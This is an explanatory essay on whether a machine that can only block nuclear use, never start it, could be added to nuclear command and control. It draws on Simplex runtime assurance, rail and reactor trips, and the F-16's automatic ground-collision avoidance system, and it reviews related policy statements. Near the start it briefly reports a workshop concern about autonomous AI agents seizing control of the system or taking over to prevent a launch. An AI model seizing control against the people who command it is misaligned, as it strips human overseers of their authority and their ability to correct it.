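# Machine vetoes on nuclear use: lessons from runtime assurance, train protection and reactor trip systems

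## What is a veto-only layer, and why consider one for nuclear forces?

Many stop signals on the London Underground have a metal arm beside the rail that is up while the signal is red. If a train runs past, the arm knocks open a valve under the leading car, which lets air out of the brake pipe and applies the emergency brakes whatever the driver does. The arm acts only on the brakes, so no fault in it can make a train set off. A spring pushes the arm up and only powered equipment holds it down, so an electrical failure leaves it up, where it will stop trains.

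A veto-only layer, also called asymmetric automation, is an automated layer that can delay, limit or block an action but cannot start one. Railways, aircraft and nuclear power stations have used such layers for decades, and their engineers share some vocabulary. A *trip* is an automatic protective action, such as braking a train or shutting down a reactor. The *monitor* is the component that watches the system and decides whether the layer must act. A trip should leave the system in a *safe state*, where it can remain without harm. A *fail-safe* design goes to that state when it loses power, a signal or a component.

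Some engineers and analysts ask whether nuclear forces could have a veto-only layer, a machine that can block the use of a weapon but never cause it. Public discussion tends to begin with the opposite case, an algorithm that decides on its own to launch, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The blocking case comes up mostly in passing. At a workshop of 30 specialists in February 2025, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), someone raised the idea that an AI agent could take over and prevent a launch. It came up amid worries about autonomous agents seizing control of the system, and it is not obvious whether the speaker meant it as a hope or a fear.

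### Always and never

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and equipment that connect nuclear forces to warnings and orders. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes it from nuclear command and control (NC2), which in US doctrine is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC2 has five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces once a decision is made. NC3 supplies the means for all five. It consists of many systems rather than a single machine. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the number of programmes in the whole US network above 200.

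An order to use a weapon comes late in this chain. Staff assess sensor reports, the president consults and decides, and a coded message goes out to crews, who check that it is authentic before acting on it. If a state plans to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, the whole sequence may have to take only minutes. In other situations, Shanahan writes, leaders may have days or weeks. A veto-only layer could sit between the president's decision and the outgoing message, at the crew's console, or in the weapon itself, where arsenals already have locks.

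Whoever designs such a chain must provide both positive and negative control. *Positive control*, the "always" side, is the assurance that the weapons will work and forces will use them whenever a proper authority orders it. *Negative control*, the "never" side, is the assurance that no weapon will detonate or launch by accident or without a proper order. These demands conflict, because each extra check on the never side takes time and can block a proper order by malfunctioning, while a quicker path to launch leaves fewer safeguards against a mistake or an impostor.

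Military sources sometimes use "positive control" in a different sense. During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command used the term for a procedure in which bomber crews flew towards their targets but turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. This procedure mainly serves the never side, so the term here means nearly the opposite of what it means in the always/never vocabulary.

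Much of the appeal of a machine that can only veto nuclear use comes from the Cold War's close calls. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes three. In September 1983, the Soviet watch officer Stanislav Petrov saw sensor readings that indicated five American missiles, perhaps 20 minutes from detonation. He reasoned that a real attack would be far larger and did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. That November, Soviet forces readied real warheads in response to a NATO exercise, Able Archer, and the US general Leonard Perroots advised against responding in kind. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy rejected the air strikes almost all his advisers recommended.

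The Brookings commentary concludes that nobody should trust a machine to decide on launch, because an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have chosen to strike in all three cases. But it also allows that AI could serve as a check on human thinking. The outcome of each episode depended on the temperament of whoever was on duty or in office, and the next person may be different. A device that could only block a launch seems to offer a second chance of restraint without raising the risk of war.

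The cases fit that hope rather loosely. Petrov held back a recommendation, Perroots advised against an alert, and Kennedy refused to approve a conventional attack. None of them stopped a nuclear order, so a gate on nuclear orders would have had nothing to block.

### The one-way argument

The reasoning behind "no extra risk" is short enough to write down. Let P be the chance, over some period, that someone orders the use of a nuclear weapon and that the forces carry the order out. Now place a gate on the path that every order must take, and suppose it blocks a share v of the orders that reach it. If nothing else changes, the chance of use becomes

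P(1 − v).

Since v lies between 0 and 1, the new figure cannot be higher than P, however poor the gate is. If P were 1% per decade (an invented figure), a gate that blocks 30% of orders would lower it to 0.7%, and a gate that never works would leave it at 1%. For most other uses of automation in nuclear forces, arithmetic does not rule out an increase in risk. A better warning sensor or a decision aid for the president might lower the chance of war or raise it.

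The phrase "if nothing else changes" covers three assumptions.

1. **The gate only blocks.** No fault, intrusion or misuse can turn it into a source of orders, or make it help a false order along.
2. **People upstream behave as before.** Leaders, planners and crews issue the same orders, as often and with the same care, as they would without the gate.
3. **The default is no use.** If no order arrives, the weapons stay where they are. Were crews under instructions to fire on losing contact with their capital, blocking a message could cause a launch.

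The conclusion follows if the three assumptions hold. All three can fail, and protective layers in industry have a history of gaining powers their designers did not intend.

The value of v has to describe what finally happens to an order, not what happens to each message. Suppose officers resend a blocked order, making up to three attempts in all, and the gate has an independent 30% chance of blocking each attempt. The gate then stops the order with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. It still cannot raise the chance of use, but almost all of its benefit is gone.

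A bigger limitation is that the argument does not account for which orders the gate blocks. P includes both uses that a proper authority ordered and uses that nobody had the right to order. A gate that blocked half of all orders at random would halve P, but no government would install it because it would remove half of the deterrent along with half of the accidents.

### Two ways to be wrong

A gate that judges orders can make two kinds of error. Protection engineers call it a *spurious trip* when a system trips although nothing was wrong, and a *failure on demand* when it fails to trip and should have. For a nuclear veto, a spurious trip means blocking a valid order, and a failure on demand means passing an invalid one.

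| | Valid order | Invalid order |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate passes it** | Correct | Failure on demand |
| **Gate blocks it** | Spurious trip | Correct |

Spurious trips damage positive control, and failures on demand damage negative control. Write s for the share of valid orders that the gate blocks, f for the share of invalid orders that it passes, and w for the share of all orders that are invalid. Then

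v = w(1 − f) + (1 − w)s.

Two gates can have the same v but differ greatly in which orders they block. As a made-up example, suppose one order in five is invalid (w = 0.2), and the gate passes one invalid order in ten (f = 0.1) and blocks one valid order in a hundred (s = 0.01). Then v is 0.188. A gate that blocked 18.8% of orders at random would have the same v, so the two would be equal under the one-way argument. But the random gate would pass about eight invalid orders in ten and block nearly one valid order in five.

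Nobody can estimate w from experience, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and there is no series of real orders to count. Railway and power station operators can learn from their trips, and a spurious trip usually causes a delay or some lost output. A spurious trip on a nuclear order could stop a state from retaliating, and an adversary would have a strong reason to try to cause one.

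In the narrow sense, an order is "invalid" if it did not come from someone entitled to give it or if it arose by accident. A gate can test for that by checking codes and authority. But if a president orders retaliation because of a false alarm, the order is authentic and a narrow gate would correctly let it through, even though this is close to the disaster that the Petrov story brings to mind. To catch such an order, the monitor would have to assess the evidence behind it and sometimes conclude that the president is mistaken, which is far harder than checking codes. The classification in the table above also depends on the definition, because stopping an authentic order counts as a spurious trip under the narrow one even when the alarm behind the order was false. A proposal for a nuclear veto therefore has to specify which orders it is meant to stop before anyone can give it an error rate.

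### What governments have promised

At the end of 2026, policy on AI and nuclear decisions consists mainly of political statements. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in a UN working paper to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. As Shanahan points out, the paper does not mention AI, and similar language was removed from a draft US declaration on military AI before publication. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement, which is not binding, built on five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University.

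Those two texts cover four of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, all except Russia. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop also counted four of the five, and noted that there was no agreement on what human control means in practice. In late 2025, the United States and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control.

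Congress included a statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. In September 2026, two Democratic lawmakers, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, wrote to President Trump asking him to seek a matching commitment from China. They believe the United States already follows the rule they want China to adopt. The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the rule requires people to stay involved in any decision on nuclear use and that AI not erode existing safeguards.

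The military's statements combine that principle with enthusiasm for AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that AI would speed up decision-making but "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". A year later his successor called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted in Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

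How far AI has already entered NC3 is disputed. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate it directly. A few months earlier, the workshop participants thought NC3 already used AI, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The disagreement is probably partly about definitions, since the participants applied the term "classic AI" to older rule-based software that merges warning data.

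Diplomacy continued in the autumn of 2026 but produced little new agreed text. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention nuclear weapons specifically.

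By contrast, the declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in the same city on November 19 addresses nuclear war but does not mention AI. Its text, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes the declaration as symbolic and notes that the dialogue has no timetable.

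In the same year, New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February, and the NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome. Perry World House sees more room for agreement on AI in the nuclear field than in many neighbouring areas, partly because militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for rules to keep up. It also observes that governments have readily disavowed algorithms that could launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

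Nearly all of this language concerns AI that launches weapons or decides to launch them. Lieu and Markey wrote that AI "should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself". A veto-only layer meets both that condition and Bessent's, because a human would still have to order every launch.

A veto is harder to reconcile with the broader formulas. Suppose a president gives a valid order, a machine blocks it, and no human can overrule the machine. It is hard to argue that humans then control the "executing" of the decision, in the words of the 2022 paper, or that the AI has remained subordinate in Cotton's sense. A defender of the veto could reply that these promises are meant to keep machines from starting a war, which blocking an order does not do. The wording supports either reading, and none of it addresses a machine that blocks a human order. An *override*, meaning an authorised human decision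 to proceed despite one particular trip, would make a veto compatible with even the strict reading. But a president acting on a false alarm could also use the override.

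## How can a simple monitor keep a complex controller safe?

A protective layer is worth adding only if people can trust it more than the thing it guards against. Control engineers have to meet this condition when they use a controller that is too complicated to prove safe in advance, such as a neural network or a large flight-control program. They usually use *runtime assurance*, which checks the system while it runs and overrides unsafe commands. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture.

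Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a tested improvement to its process because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The standard protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and take the majority output. This guards against a broken computer, but not against a design error, which every copy shares. It also makes upgrades awkward, because new software on a minority of the computers is outvoted, while a bug in new software on a majority makes the system fail.

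### How Simplex works

A Simplex system has four parts:

1. a *primary controller*, which performs well but which nobody has verified;
2. a *backup controller*, which is simpler, performs less well, and has been proved safe;
3. a monitor, which checks whether the primary's commands are safe to carry out;
4. a switch, which connects one of the two controllers to the machine.

Many times a second, sensors measure the state of the machine and the primary computes a command. The monitor predicts where that command would take the machine and checks whether the backup could still recover from there. If it could, the switch passes the command on unchanged; otherwise, the system trips and the switch sends the backup's command instead. The switch can also return control to the primary once the machine is safe and stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

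The check does not depend on how the primary works, so the primary can even be a person. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a patient who presses a button for morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, yet the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. In an early demonstration of Simplex, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software. They could insert any bug into the application, and Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

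Sorting a list illustrates the idea. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A short verified routine then checks in one pass whether the output is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The result is always correct and usually arrives quickly, because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

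In physical control, there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the correct one, so Sha uses a weaker test. The monitor rejects any command that might make the system unstable and accepts the rest. It lets a poor command through as long as the backup could still recover from its effects.

### Simplicity or diversity?

An older approach to design errors is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questions the common belief that this diversity makes software robust. He bases his argument on how complexity and available resources affect reliability.

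A rough calculation shows what is at stake. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, begins with the standard formula for the chance that a system runs for a time t without failing,

R(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the failure rate. Now assume that λ rises in proportion to a program's complexity and falls in proportion to the effort its developers put in. A fixed budget that pays for three versions instead of one then gives each version three times the failure rate.

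Whether voting makes up for this depends on how reliable a single program with the whole budget would be. If it would fail on 9.5% of missions, each of the three cheaper versions fails on about 26%, and at least two fail together on about 17%, so the vote is less reliable than the single program. If the single program would fail on only 1% of missions, each cheaper version fails on about 3%, and the vote fails on only 0.26%. Voting is therefore much more reliable when the programs are already good, provided that the versions fail independently.

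Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in the 1980s, and found that they fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. They defend this work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) points out that even small correlations remove much of the benefit. In the 1% example, if a tenth of each version's failures were common to all three, the vote would fail on 0.5% of missions, about twice as often as if the failures were independent. If a third were common, it would fail on 1.1%, and the single program would be the better choice.

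Under the same assumptions, reducing complexity is a more dependable way to improve reliability. A program a tenth as complex, developed with the same effort, has a tenth of the failure rate and may be small enough to prove correct formally. Simplex therefore concentrates development effort on the backup controller, the monitor and the switch, and tolerates errors in the primary controller.

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software developed specifically for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. The 747 laws are hardly simple in the everyday sense, but Sha counts them as simple because long use has left few states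 that still need checking. In his scheme, a long service record can therefore partly substitute for a proof.

According to *GURU* (2026), the nuclear power industry's main worry about digital equipment is *common-cause failure*, in which one cause, such as a software fault in every identical copy, disables several redundant components together. The established defence is design diversity. This approach differs less from Sha's than it may seem, because Simplex also relies on two different designs, and the 777 still replicates its hardware. Sha objects to developing several complex versions when one of them could be simple.

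### States that are safe and states that only look safe

A monitor needs an exact definition of "safe". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that does not yet violate the safety rule. The *safe set* is the part of the constraint set from which the controller can still avoid a violation for all future time. A monitor that checked only the constraint set would let a car drive at a wall until the moment of impact.

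Their standard example is a vehicle moving in a straight line towards a wall. Let x₁ be its position in metres, with the wall at x₁ = 0 and the vehicle on the negative side, and let x₂ be its speed towards the wall in metres per second. Its acceleration u can be anything from −1 m/s² (full braking) to +1 m/s².

The constraint set is every state with x₁ ≤ 0. To find the safe set, work out the stopping distance. Full braking from speed x₂ takes x₂ seconds at an average speed of x₂/2, so the vehicle covers x₂²/2 metres. It has −x₁ metres available. It can stop in time if x₂²/2 ≤ −x₁, or

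−2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

This applies when x₂ is positive. A vehicle that is stationary or moving away only has to be on the correct side of the wall.

At a distance of 8 metres (x₁ = −8) the condition becomes 16 − x₂² ≥ 0, so the highest safe speed is 4 metres per second. A vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop, so even with full braking it will hit the wall two seconds later, at 3 metres per second. During those two seconds it is still in the constraint set, although no controller can prevent the collision.

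The safe set depends on the backup as well as on the wall. If the vehicle's brakes were half as strong, it would have to slow down much earlier, so its safe set would be smaller and its primary controller would have less freedom.

### When to switch

Call the left-hand side of the condition the margin, h = −2x₁ − x₂². It is large when the vehicle is far away or slow, and zero at the edge of the safe set. The backup has to take over before h reaches zero, so the rule is to choose a small buffer ε, let the primary drive while h ≥ ε, and apply the backup when h < ε. (Hobbs and colleagues print their general switching condition with the inequality the other way round, which would engage the backup in the safest states and release it at the edge. Their step-by-step algorithm has the rule right.)

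That algorithm looks one step ahead instead of using a buffer. Suppose the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall at 3.9 metres per second, and each command lasts a tenth of a second. The monitor works out what each command from the primary would lead to:

| Command from the primary | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate (+1) | 4.0 | 7.605 | 8.000 | Backup brakes instead |
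| Coast (0) | 3.9 | 7.610 | 7.605 | Passes |
| Brake (−1) | 3.8 | 7.615 | 7.220 | Passes |

Coasting passes with half a centimetre to spare. A tenth of a second later the monitor would reject it.

Few real machines have a safe set that can be written in one line of algebra. For the rest, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted state. It checks that the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a state the machine can maintain indefinitely, such as parked at the roadside or, for an aircraft, flying in a holding circle. This avoids calculating the whole safe set in advance, but small simulation errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

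The designer also has to decide when the primary gets control back. An *unlatched* system returns it as soon as the danger condition clears. Near the boundary this can cause chatter, in which the backup brakes until the condition clears, then the primary accelerates until the condition returns. The cycle can repeat several times a second and wear the equipment. A *latched* system leaves the backup in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the machine reaching a particular state, or a human operator deciding to return control after investigating the problem. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, for instance, holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

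Another way to avoid abrupt switching is to adjust the primary's command instead of replacing it. Such a filter finds the command closest to the primary's that still satisfies a safety condition. In the wall example, a simple condition is that h may not shrink faster than h units per second. Since h changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u), this means

u ≤ h/(2x₂) − 1.

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than Simplex without a buffer. At 3 metres per second and 8 metres from the wall, the filter allows an acceleration of at most 0.17 metres per second squared. It requires half braking at 6 metres and full braking at 4.5 metres. Simplex would not override the primary controller until about 4.5 metres, and would then brake as hard as it could.

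Researchers disagree about how well filters behave in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say they produce smooth commands without chatter. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can still cause chatter, and that the calculation may not finish in time. Filters are also less suited to nuclear orders, because they need a command they can reduce by degrees, and an order to use a weapon offers little to adjust except timing and scope.

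### Verifying less and intervening less

Classic Simplex requires a verified backup, which is hard to build for complicated machines, and a cautious monitor may trip too often. Much of the later work tries to reduce one of these problems.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not need a verified backup controller. The monitor always stores one complete plan that it has already checked. At each step the backup proposes a new plan that begins with the primary controller's command, and the monitor accepts it only if a simulation shows that it would keep the machine safe indefinitely. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the stored plan. The monitor starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe one, so neither controller has to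 be correct for the machine to stay safe.

In one test, simulated F-16s used neural networks to avoid each other. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With a monitor added, the closest approach was 1,602 feet, above the required minimum of 1,500 feet.

The paper's safety theorem needs only an initial safe plan and a monitor that never accepts an unsafe one. Mehmood and colleagues note that a monitor that rejects every new plan would satisfy it, so they also prove that the primary keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable. This second theorem further requires a backup that finds a safe plan whenever one exists and a monitor that accepts every safe plan. A nuclear gate could likewise maintain negative control with one well-built part, but it would need every part to work well for positive control.

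Jäger and colleagues use several verified backup controllers instead of one, so that the primary controller can stray further before a backup has to take over. For a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path, they certified two backups, a slow one that can recover from more positions and a faster one that recovers sooner. The monitor also considers only the bends ahead, because a position the robot can't recover from on one bend may be safe on another. In simulation, with only the slow backup available, it took over when the robot was on average 0.406 metres off its path. With both available, the average was 0.439 metres, about 8% further.

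Other designs let the safe and complex parts share information. In Neural Simplex, limited information from the backup helps the primary avoid needless trips. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this cooperation to perception, the interpretation of sensor data. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a high-level command would leave the vehicle able to finish its journey, for example by reaching its checkpoints within its remaining budget. Earlier work concentrated on immediate dangers such as collisions, so this check comes closer to testing whether a command is wise.

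### What the guarantee rests on

Simplex's mathematical proof applies to a model of the machine. Suppose the vehicle's brakes slow it at 0.8 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 1. At 8 metres from the wall and 4 metres per second, the monitor still classifies the state as safe, but the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.8 metres per second. A designer who allowed for weak brakes would lower the speed limit at that distance from 4 to about 3.6 metres per second, giving up some performance to protect against an imperfect model.

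Jäger and colleagues measured this effect. In 1,000 simulated runs of each set-up, they made the primary steer the wrong way for three seconds. A monitor that looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead always kept the simulated robot, which moved according to the equations used in the proof, within its 1-metre limit. The real robot's motion differed slightly from those equations, and with the same monitor it strayed as far as 11 metres. Looking half a second ahead was enough for either backup alone but not for the pair. Only a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept every set-up within the limit. The researchers found this margin by trial rather than deriving it from the proof.

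The monitor also depends on its sensors, which can be harder to trust than the controller. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a monitor should be verifiable, tolerant (few spurious trips) and sensitive (few failures on demand), and that for self-driving cars a conventional monitor cannot be all three. In their example of driving in snow, a monitor that treats every laser reflection as an obstacle brakes for snowflakes, but one that crudely ignores small reflections may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles is probably too complex to verify.

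Their solution resembles the sorting example. The complex controller must submit sensor readings as evidence that its action is safe, and the monitor only checks that evidence. The sensors digitally sign their readings, so the controller can choose which ones to submit but cannot forge them. The readings still have to be accurate, and an adversary may try to corrupt them at the sensor. Designers can allow for sensor errors of a limited size, but an attacker who controls a sensor can introduce larger ones.

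A shared fault can make the monitor and the primary controller fail together. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared power, processors, memory and timing among the things a safety case has to examine. Runtime assurance also adds parts that can break and gives attackers more targets, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

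The designer must also be able to define the safe set. In the wall example, it follows from the laws of motion. For a nuclear order, the designer could list the acceptable codes and authorised senders, but no comparable formula distinguishes a real attack from a false alarm.

Finally, the backup action has to work. When Simplex rejects a command, it sends one of its own, whereas a pure block only withholds the command. One example of a pure block is an *interlock*, a device that makes an action impossible unless set conditions are met, such as the mechanism that keeps a lift's doors shut while the lift is moving. In the original Simplex design the backup was optional, and Sha and colleagues intended it for equipment that is not fail-safe. If a monitor only withholds the accelerator from a vehicle that is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, the vehicle will coast into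 the wall, so it needs a backup that brakes.

A gate on nuclear orders would normally be a pure block, able to withhold an order but not to send one. That makes it easier to build, because there is no recovery manoeuvre to design or verify. It also limits the damage that a faulty gate can do directly, whereas an aircraft's recovery system, given bad navigation data, could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. But the gate's only backup action is to do nothing, so it protects people only when doing nothing is safe.

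## What did automatic ground-collision avoidance teach about interrupting a pilot?

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, three-quarters of the F-16 pilots who die in crashes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which is called controlled flight into terrain. Often the pilot has lost track of which way is up or has passed out in a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in September 2014, briefly takes control and flies the aircraft clear. It follows the Simplex pattern, with the pilot as the primary controller, but it is not strictly a veto-only layer because it commands its own manoeuvre. Its designers still had to decide when a machine may interrupt a trained human and how to stop that human from switching it off.

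In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the turn became a dive, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up". His instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, told Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* that he did not know whether the student had woken up or the system had acted until he learned it from the cockpit recording.

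### Predicting the crash

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. Air Force Magazine describes the next steps, drawing on an interview with Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The computer locates the aircraft by GPS and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead, and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points. It also constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled to wings level and pulled 5 g. When that path would touch the profile, with a buffer added, the computer starts the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

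The calculation has to be continuous because the height needed for a recovery varies so much. An aircraft that pulls n g at a constant speed V, from a dive at angle γ with its wings already level, loses a height of

(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 400 knots and 5 g, this is about 50 feet from a 10-degree dive and about 1,700 feet from a 60-degree dive. A fixed minimum altitude that was high enough for the steep dive would rule out low flying. The F-22 programme accepted that compromise. It kept the automatic manoeuvres but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude.

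### Six warnings that changed nothing

Before Auto GCAS, engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16, but Burns said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. One reason is that an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, plus 15 seconds of recovery, which is far longer than the student over Arizona had. The systems also often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

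Burns was promoting the replacement, and an unchanged accident rate could hide some benefit if the flying had become more dangerous. But the US Navy has come to a similar view. Its Super Hornets already warn pilots about terrain, yet the Navy said in its 2026 budget request that an automatic system could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. It is about to install one, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

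This history counts only partly against a nuclear safeguard that warns without blocking. A president who receives a warning is awake and can act on it, but may still learn to ignore a system that warns too often.

The Air Force could have had automatic recovery much sooner. Airman Magazine reports that Auto GCAS was fully functional in the early 1990s, but that the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too slowly or being incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical faults. Two years earlier, a test pilot and a photographer had died when their jet, which didn't have the system, flew into the ground. Air Force Reserve Command quotes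 the commander of the pilot's old squadron as saying that an automatic recovery could have saved them.

### How late should it act?

To avoid annoying pilots, the engineers needed to know when a recovery would feel premature. They measured this in *time available*, how long the aircraft could continue before even the best recovery would scrape the ground.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they reached their comfort threshold. After each run they rated their timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. The anxiety ratings helped to show whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The engineers used these results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts when less than 1.5 seconds is available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the interruption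 is not a nuisance. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) calls this interval the *nuisance budget*.

(Air Force Magazine gives the 1.5 seconds as time before impact, which cannot be right for steep dives. In the 60-degree dive above, an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact is less than 900 feet up and needs about 1,700 feet to pull out.)

Burns said that the team designed the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds available. That is too late for a pilot to recover unaided but early enough for a computer. A pilot who is still diving at that point has almost certainly lost awareness of the ground, so the system can intervene without identifying the cause. This timing let the designers avoid most of the usual trade-off between intervening unnecessarily and failing to intervene when needed.

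An equivalent interval is hard to find for a nuclear order. Auto GCAS responds when a pilot has failed to do something that any alert pilot would have done by then, whereas a gate would have to respond to something a leader has done. There is also no counterpart to a test flight that would show what a well-informed leader would have done instead.

### Why avoiding collisions came last

The designers ranked three requirements, with the system's actual purpose at the bottom:

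1. *Do no harm.* The system must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger. It stays inactive during aerial refuelling, for example, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.
2. *Do not impede.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without interruption. The system also stays inactive during landing.
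3. *Avoid collisions.*

The order makes sense because the system is rarely needed. By 2022 the Air Force had counted 12 rescued F-16s in a fleet of more than 600 equipped aircraft, or roughly one rescue for every 400 aircraft-years of service. If each aircraft had one false activation per decade, there would be about 40 for every rescue, and a sudden roll and climb in close formation could cause a collision. Even a small amount of harm in ordinary flying could cancel the benefit.

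Pilots could also switch the system off and lose its protection entirely. Hobbs and colleagues report that the ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. They also cite a pilot who said that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to turn it off. A spurious trip can thus cause a later failure on demand, because the protection is no longer running.

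Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots said they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms, and secondly because they had seen it work reliably in testing. They also liked the manoeuvre, which matched their own training, and a pair of chevrons on the head-up display that move together as an activation approaches. The sample was small, and some of the researchers had worked on collision avoidance or on testing the F-16. Test pilots also know far more about a new system than most pilots who will fly with it. Still, the importance of false alarms fits what happened to the earlier warning systems.

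Officers in a nuclear chain of command would have less to go on, since they could watch a gate handle only exercises.

### Leaving the pilot in charge

Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or select a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. This gives the final say to the person whose mistake the system should correct. The override doesn't reduce protection in cases like the one over Arizona, because an unconscious pilot cannot use it. It is riskier with a disoriented pilot, who may be sure that the machine is wrong, and a leader who believed a false alarm would be equally sure.

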